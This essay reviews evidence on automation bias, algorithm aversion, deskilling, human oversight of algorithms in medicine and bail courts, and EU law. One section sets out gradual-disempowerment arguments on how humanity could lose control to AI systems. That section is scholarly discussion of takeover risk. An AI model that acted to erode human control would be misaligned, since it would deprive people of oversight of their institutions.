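According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate in medicine comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced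 radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These figures compare ratings made with correct and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

A cockpit aid covers a few known events, but people can ask a chatbot about almost anything. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes this as a new option to "defer thinking entirely, on any question, at any moment". In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to test how often people take that option. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

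In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 79.8% of the time.

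That figure exaggerates the harm, because many of these people would have made the same mistake alone. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. A chatbot that was right half the time would have raised average accuracy to about 51%. If it had been right only 36% of the time, average accuracy would have been the same with or without it.

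Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers from it. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither pay nor feedback. But they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

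Doctors can defer to wrong AI advice even after training. NEJM Clinician summarised a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. All could consult ChatGPT, but researchers had planted serious errors in the advice some received. About 70% of the doctors consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The review adds that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

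### Cost, speed and blame

An organisation may want to hand decisions to computers even if all its staff are sceptical. Suppose an insurer's staff decide 1,000 claims at $40 each and wrongly refuse 50 of them. Software would decide them at $2 each but wrongly refuse 80. Switching to software would save the insurer $38,000 and cause 30 more wrongful refusals. If each wrongful refusal costs the customer $2,000, customers lose an extra $60,000 and the change does more harm than good. The insurer still gains, because it keeps the $2,000 whenever a customer doesn't appeal.

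Speed is another attraction. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong (2023) reported for the news organisation ProPublica that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of an automated system. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which means they had left the decision to the system. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine tests.

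Competition makes it harder to wait for evidence. If a rival automates and cuts its prices, an insurer that still pays staff to read claims will lose customers, who can easily compare premiums but not rates of wrongful refusal. The insurer then loses more by waiting for a trial, but the people whose claims it decides gain nothing from the hurry. A regulator can ease this pressure by requiring every insurer to run the same trial.

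People can also blame a machine when a decision goes wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Alex Albright, 2023) examines bail decisions in which an algorithm recommended leniency to judges in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40%. Albright's explanation is that it protects judges from blame if the defendant later commits a violent crime. This can be good, since judges who fear a scandal may otherwise jail too many people, but they would have the same protection when following a bad recommendation.

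Doctors have a similar incentive. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, the jurors were less inclined to hold a doctor liable for following the advice than for rejecting it. But doctors who rejected advice to give an unusual treatment, and gave the standard one instead, got no similar protection.

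### When people refuse a machine's advice

Other experiments seem to show the opposite, the algorithm aversion that Woods described in patients. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people could tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example when predicting how well business students would do. People were less likely to choose the model if they had first watched it make forecasts, and therefore some mistakes, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

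Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found a preference for machines in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise it. They measured the weight that people put on the advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. They measured reliance by how far people moved their estimates toward the advice. For example, someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 160 pounds, receives advice of 180 and changes the estimate to 170 has moved halfway, which is scored as 0.5. Academic researchers whom they asked to predict the result had expected the reverse.

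The two findings are compatible because the experiments differed. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and had to choose between it and a person, while Logg's had seen no failures and could move their own estimates part of the way towards the advice. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

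In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019) that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than with those that seem objective. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti showed that people are less willing to use even the best available algorithm when outcomes are hard to predict, because they would rather take a chance on a human forecast that might turn out almost perfect.

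Visible mistakes make people warier of machines, but in many consequential decisions the mistakes are hard to see. A driver notices at once when the car brakes for no reason, whereas a benefits officer may never hear from a claimant whom the software wrongly rejected. Automation bias should be strongest where errors go unnoticed like this, so public distrust gives little protection against a system like Robodebt in its first months.

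Doctors may also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good answers, and others may not have known what to ask.

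*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. They could not distinguish the notes of doctors in the chatbot groups from those of other doctors. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against automation bias, because a doctor who defers to a chatbot that is usually right will write much the same notes as one who works out the answer independently.

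### From Kaczynski to "Gradual Disempowerment"

Some pessimists argue that many small handovers, each reasonable in itself, could cost people control over their societies. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) contains the best-known version of this argument. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was troubled by a passage he read in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He then learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but still "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

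Kaczynski's argument, together with the loss of skill that later writers stress, runs as follows:

1. Machines come to make better decisions than people.
2. People let them make more and more decisions, because the results are better.
3. People lose the skills to decide for themselves, and institutions come to depend on the machines.
4. Taking decisions back would then do so much damage that nobody can afford to try.

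People could lose power to machines without deliberately surrendering it or having it seized. Kaczynski thought that running society would become too complex for people to manage, so that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy cited a harsher prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to displace people in a completely free market, much as more efficient mammals once displaced South American marsupials. Moravec added that governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

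Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because these institutions needed people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them. People could still vote for laws to restrain companies, but companies that had grown rich from AI could influence politics and culture to prevent this. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

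In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook (2025) expects people to lose control even if AI acts in humanity's best interests. He argues that once a machine makes better choices than people do, it becomes illogical for them to insist on making worse ones. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian run someone's life, as the singer Britney Spears's father ran hers for 13 years. Krook also holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, but this value judgment doesn't make the loss of control any more likely.

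The comparison with a conservatorship is incomplete, because a guardian can overrule a person, while people often ignore even good advice. Krook therefore assumes that institutions will start to resist human decisions, which would turn advice into compulsion. The malpractice experiment gives this assumption some support, since jurors punished doctors for rejecting a machine's standard advice. Insurers might likewise charge people more for driving their own cars.

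The evidence for the early steps is mixed. Machines make better decisions than people in some fields, but people also defer to machines that decide worse than they do, so drift could begin without the improvement that Kaczynski assumed. Algorithm aversion works against this drift, at least where people can see the machine's mistakes. The later steps depend on how quickly people lose skills and whether they can regain them.

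### Loss of skill

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provided the most direct medical evidence in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

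A fall of that size matters because missed adenomas can turn into cancers. But the study was observational, so some other change may have caused the fall. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had built up over more than 2,000 examinations. Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for the machine to point things out, a habit they might lose as quickly as they picked it up.

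If the effect is real, it also means that a machine can pass the threshold because people have got worse. A system that found adenomas in 25% of these patients would have been worse than the doctors before the AI arrived but better than they were three months later. Anyone who compared it only with its current users would mistake their decline for the machine's progress.

Pilots seem to keep some skills much better than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. If the same is true elsewhere, people will lose the ability to judge a situation before the ability to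 act on it, and they would need that judgement to notice that a machine had gone wrong.

AI can also stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse than them on a later exam taken without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Deskilling therefore depends partly on design, which gives optimists some reason for hope, though a hospital or school that is short of time may prefer the version that gives answers.

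The evidence for a general decline in thinking is much weaker. Krook cites a survey of 319 office workers by Microsoft researchers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But people are poor judges of how hard they think, and someone with good reason to trust a tool should spend less effort checking it.

### Taking decisions back

Optimists reply that people have always relied on tools and specialists without losing control. Airline passengers can't fly the plane, and most patients couldn't read their own scans. When Joy told the computer designer Danny Hillis his worries, Hillis, talking about people merging with robots, answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. His answer is less comforting than it sounds, since people can get used to bad changes too.

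People have sometimes taken decisions back from machines, which offers some support for the optimists. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road within weeks of a single crash. Even Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, was ended. In each case, though, people could still do the work without the machine. The navy could find instructors, and San Francisco had plenty of human drivers. Reversal would be harder if a generation of radiologists had trained with AI and hospitals had hired half as many of them.

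Relying on a specialist is also safe for reasons that may not carry over to AI. A patient who doubts a surgeon can ask another, whose mistakes will probably be different, but hospitals that use the same model will all get the same mistakes. Even skilled surgeons depend on other people for their income and their licence to practise. Kulveit and colleagues think this mutual dependence has kept earlier handovers safe, and that AI could remove it.

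Oil offers a partial test of the idea from Kulveit and colleagues, because a government that lives on oil revenue needs its taxpayers less. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that oil made them more authoritarian. So it is far from settled whether governments stop serving people they no longer need for revenue. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices, so they are a mild version of the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

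For a single institution, the danger is easier to see and to prevent. When an agency sends staff a random sample of cases to check its machine, the work also preserves their skills. Once the machine is better than the staff, however, this practice adds mistakes. If staff make mistakes in 8% of cases and the machine in 5%, an agency that sends staff 10,000 cases a year accepts about 300 extra mistakes, plus the wages. It does this every year to guard against a failure that may never come, while a competitor that sends no cases to staff will have lower costs and, as long as the machine works, make fewer mistakes.

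## Whether a human supervisor makes the handover safe

Many optimists and pessimists settle on the same compromise, in which a machine advises and a person decides. This protects people only if the person improves on the machine's answers. A supervisor who always agrees leaves the decision to the machine, as Cigna's doctors did. Frequent disagreement can help, but it can also make a good machine's decisions worse.

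### When overruling the machine helps

Suppose a machine decides 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A supervisor reviews them all, corrects 4 of the errors and overturns 8 answers that were right. There are now 14 errors, 6 of the machine's and 8 of her own, so the machine would have done better without her. Only 4 of her 12 overrides were right. If every error is equally bad, more than half of a supervisor's overrides must be right for supervision to reduce the number of errors.

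This supervisor is not incompetent. She overturned 40% of the wrong answers and only 9% of the right ones, so she can tell them apart to some extent. But there were nine times as many right answers for her to spoil. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and she overturns a share a of its wrong answers and a share b of its right ones, she reduces errors when

a × e > b × (1 − e), which is the same as a / b > (1 − e) / e

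If a machine is wrong 10% of the time, the supervisor's overrides improve its results only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg has the same odds. She is only 4.5 times as likely, so she would improve the results of a machine that was wrong more than about 18% of the time and worsen those of a more accurate one. A hospital that found its doctors' overrides useful should therefore check again after each upgrade, because if the new machine is wrong in only 1% of cases, the required ratio is 99.

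The formula assumes yes-or-no decisions, where overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one. A doctor choosing among hundreds of diseases may replace one wrong diagnosis with another, which makes it even harder for a supervisor to help. But the errors may not be equally bad. If the 4 errors she corrected were missed cancers and the 8 she added were needless biopsies, she did more good than harm as long as a missed cancer is more than twice as bad as a needless biopsy.

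Suppose a supervisor makes 20 errors working alone and 14 working with the machine, while the machine makes 10 on its own. A study that compared only her results with and without the machine would report a success, even though the machine makes fewer errors without her.

### Experiments with people and machines together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate comparisons. To combine results on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

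People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone did better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns. The participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and got advice from equally accurate AI systems.

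| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 answers the AI gave, people changed four more from right to wrong than from wrong to right with the hotel reviews, but corrected 17 more than they spoiled with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, that is a problem for human oversight, because the case for handing a decision to a machine is strongest where people are worse at it than the machine, and those same people would supervise it.

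The comparison is a little unfair to human-AI combinations, because researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, and in a small experiment the higher scorer has often been lucky. An institution also may not know in advance which partner is better. Tossing a coin to choose between the person and the AI for the hotel reviews would have given an expected accuracy of 64%, less than the 69% that people achieved with the AI. Human supervision can therefore be a reasonable precaution until someone has tested the machine properly, though it can become a burden after that.

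The type of work mattered too. Combinations showed a performance loss on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They seemed to show a gain on creative tasks such as writing, but there were only 34 comparisons and the gain could have been due to chance.

Most of those systems were older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap, so it is too early to conclude that human-AI combinations are getting worse.

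Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The other 91% can show whether AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone, which is the question for anyone relying on a human supervisor. The AI agents may also have made mistakes that went undetected, since Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. Still, the two analyses reach the same result from almost entirely different studies.

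### Judges with a risk score

Most of those experiments took place outside real institutions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the score, called the Public Safety Assessment, for each arrested person but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

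In the first 1,891 cases, the judge's choice matched the score's recommendation 70% of the time when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had. So the score had some influence, but the judge still often disagreed with it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same cases to test whether seeing the score made the judge more accurate. A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to offend, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second error directly, because of selective labels, but random assignment lets researchers measure how much the score changes its frequency. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 cases, and 750 people in each would behave if released on a signature bond. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the score and 610 with it,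 the number who face needless cash bail falls from 150 to 140. Researchers never learn the figure of 750, but they don't need it, because the difference is 10 whatever the total.

The score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the score every time would have been worse than leaving the judge alone. The score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25%, and its extra severity fell largely on people who would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a range of weights for the two errors. For the risk of missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if needless cash bail was counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The score was not clearly better at any weight they tried.

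*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, covers two years of follow-up. Seeing the score changed some decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, judges gave a signature bond to 45% when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. But across all cases, the rate of new crime was 28% when the judge saw the score and 27% when the judge didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

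Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and the type of bail seemed to make little difference, since only about 5% of people would have behaved differently under another type. If the second explanation is right, even perfect advice could have done very little. The trial is therefore a good reason not to expect much from this score in this court, but only weak evidence about what a judge could do with a better adviser.

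Angelova and colleagues studied a different court, in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overruled the algorithm. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. This separates judges who only want to release more people from judges who disagree with the algorithm about which people are dangerous. To account for the missing outcomes of detained defendants, they compared lenient judges with stricter ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York.

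On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by making exceptions at random. If New York's judges overruled a model in the same way, they could undo much of the improvement that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated there.

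The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and for similar defendants, but made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to earlier cases, jailing more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

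A court would have to measure judges' overrides to identify the good judges, because it could not pick them out from their personnel files. They had similar demographics, politics and years of experience to the rest, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The Dane County judge beat the algorithm and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not, but the two comparisons differ. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, while Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County recommendations unchanged, including a cut-off harsher than the judge's. A score that ranks defendants reasonably well but has a bad cut-off would do well in the first comparison and badly in the second. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the wider literature, concludes that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

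### Oversight as cover

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks unreliable supervision can be worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage a person to oversee a government algorithm. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, and that the policies do further harm because officials believe they work.

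An agency that wants to buy a doubtful system will face questions about errors and bias. If it can answer that an official makes every final decision, the questions may stop, although nobody has shown that the official catches the errors. The agency then adopts a system it might otherwise have rejected, with what Green calls a "false sense of security". When something goes wrong, the vendor can blame the official for accepting the advice, and the agency can say it followed the rules.

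He would instead require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify the choice publicly, produce evidence that the proposed supervision works, and give the public a chance to review and reject the plan.

The evidence on judges supports Green's first claim fairly well, though the best 10% in Angelova and colleagues' study are an exception. His second claim depends on what agencies would do without oversight rules. The rules do harm if agencies would otherwise have rejected a flawed system, but if they would have bought it anyway, even a mediocre supervisor might catch a few disasters. Robodebt suggests that some agencies would use a flawed system without oversight rules to justify it, since Australian officials pressed on with a scheme that their own lawyers had doubted.

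### What European law requires

Two European Union laws rely on human oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

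The word "solely" creates the kind of loophole that worries Green, because an organisation can try to avoid the article by adding an official who approves everything. European regulators have said that such token involvement does not count. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even when the lender formally makes the choice.

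The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that governments appeared to have dropped the rewrite from an early compromise text. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments had agreed their position and would negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until those talks produce a law.

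Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

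Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing benefit claims, creditworthiness and job applicants. It will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency could therefore keep using an existing system for more than three years without meeting these requirements.

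Even then, Article 14 will mainly guarantee that a supervisor can overrule the machine. The supervisor who turned 10 errors into 14 could satisfy it fully, since she understood the system, used her own judgment and reversed its output. The article also covers only the risk of trusting a machine too much, although distrusting a good machine does the same kind of damage. A regulator could improve on this by requiring institutions to record overrides and test whether they help.

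### How defenders would improve supervision

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the machine advised and the person made the final decision. The poor results are therefore little evidence about other ways of combining people and machines, and the reviewers do not conclude that the two should work separately.

Defenders often propose better interfaces, such as ones that explain the machine's answer or show how confident it is. In the 2024 analysis, neither feature made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI's answers came with explanations, but that does not show that they did better than the AI alone. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that a court could also help its judges by telling them which facts the algorithm already includes and training them to look only for relevant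 facts it lacks, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail.

Another proposal is to send people only the cases in which the machine is unsure. Suppose the machine marks 20 of its 100 cases as uncertain, and 7 of its 10 errors are among them. If a person decides those 20 cases and gets 4 wrong, the total falls to 7 errors, the person's 4 plus the 3 that the machine made confidently. The person only needs to beat the machine's 35% error rate on the uncertain cases, and can't add errors to the other 80. But if the uncertain cases are also hard for people, and the person gets 8 wrong, the total rises to 11. Routing also leaves the 3 confident errors uncorrected, and these may be the most dangerous because nobody looks at them.

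The evidence for dividing work this way is promising but thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain over the better partner could have been due to chance (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). By 2026 the association between dividing the work and better results was clearer, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that it may reflect other features of the same experiments. The Swedish breast screening trial is a practical example, since its software decided whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

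In Dane County, the best available routing rule would have helped very little because the score was a weak guide. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the court should show the judge the score only when it flagged a risk of violence and the other risks were also fairly high. That rule would have cut the judge's error rate for new crime by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

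Defenders also want a named person to answer for the result, because they think people judge more carefully when their own reputation is at stake. Elections offer a partial test. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed. Voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes but not about jailed ones who would have behaved, so elections don't provide quite the accountability that defenders have in mind. But employers and newspapers notice the same errors.

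A named person can also use the machine to deflect blame, as Albright thinks bail judges did. An official who will be blamed for overruling the machine, but blamed little for agreeing with it, has good reason to approve whatever it recommends.

Making someone responsible for the results of the whole system would weaken that incentive. This person would need to see the outcomes of both accepted and rejected recommendations, and have the power to change the supervisors' instructions or switch the machine off. Someone who counts the outcomes can see that a supervisor's 12 overrides turned 10 errors into 14, which the supervisor can't see while handling one case at a time.

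## Decisions that some would keep human however good machines become

An institution can count errors to find out whether a machine decides better than its staff, but Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that for some decisions the result should not settle who decides. He had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes him expressing alarm at how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

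In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is a calculation that can be programmed. Choosing takes judgment, which can draw on emotions and compare unlike things without turning them into numbers. A judge, for example, might have to weigh a defendant's duty to a sick parent against a neighbourhood's fear of burglary, with no common scale for the two.

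This describes how such choices feel, but a judge who makes them every week still weighs competing considerations, and someone who studied enough of the decisions could estimate the weights. Simple decision trees already reproduce many bail decisions accurately.

Weizenbaum's main claim does not depend on the distinction. He accepted that computers might reach "correct" decisions in court or in psychiatry, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In the same passage, which Berry (2024) reprints in *Judging Computation*, he argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. This second objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise machine, but the first still would, because Weizenbaum meant it to hold "always and necessarily".

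Weizenbaum defended the permanent version in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but thought it would learn about the world so differently from a child that its intelligence would stay alien to some human affairs. He also feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford University, reduced the book to a short argument in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976): it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, computers can never fully understand human problems, and so it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. He replied that people sometimes want anonymity, as when they vote. He also warned that, taken to extremes, the argument ranks the worst human decision-makers above the best possible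 program. The bail research supports him, since judges who see the whole person also see the person's race, and some decide worse because of it.

### McCarthy and Moor

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in his review. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He objected more seriously to Weizenbaum's use of the word "obscenity" for some research. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976), he asked for a definition that would let a graduate student know in advance which work was forbidden.

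The two men also disagreed about what counts as a cure. Weizenbaum compared machine psychotherapy to prefrontal lobotomy, brain surgery that "cured" some mental disorders while doing terrible harm. McCarthy answered that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He considered damage to a patient's self-image a side effect that researchers should test for, as they would with a drug. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature in 1976, but not immoral.

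*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Michael Heinz and colleagues, reports a trial of this sort, in which 106 adults got access to a therapy chatbot and another 104 went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression, more than among those on the waiting list. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a therapist, so it doesn't show that the machine has passed the threshold. Users also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. McCarthy could count that as a benefit, but Weizenbaum found the same attachment to ELIZA disturbing. More trials would not settle this part of their dispute, which is about whether the attachment is good.

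The philosopher James Moor took a middle position in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that how well a computer decides is a matter for evidence, and that nobody yet had enough to say whether computers would match people at most decisions. Someone who bets on horses builds up a clear record of wins and losses, but a professor who gives grades has no such record, so other people have to judge the reasons for each grade. Moor thought they could judge a computer's reasons in the same way. He also rejected Weizenbaum's objection that computers are outsiders to human affairs, since a visiting doctor may know more about an illness than anyone in the village.

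Moor then considered three general limits on computers and rejected them all. The first, that computers should never make decisions people want to make, would lead to avoidable deaths if computers were much better at diagnosis. The second, that computers should never make decisions people make better, would keep people in dull or dangerous work, such as long space flights. The third, that people must always be able to override computers, would be harmful if computers drove safely and accidents rose sharply whenever people took over.

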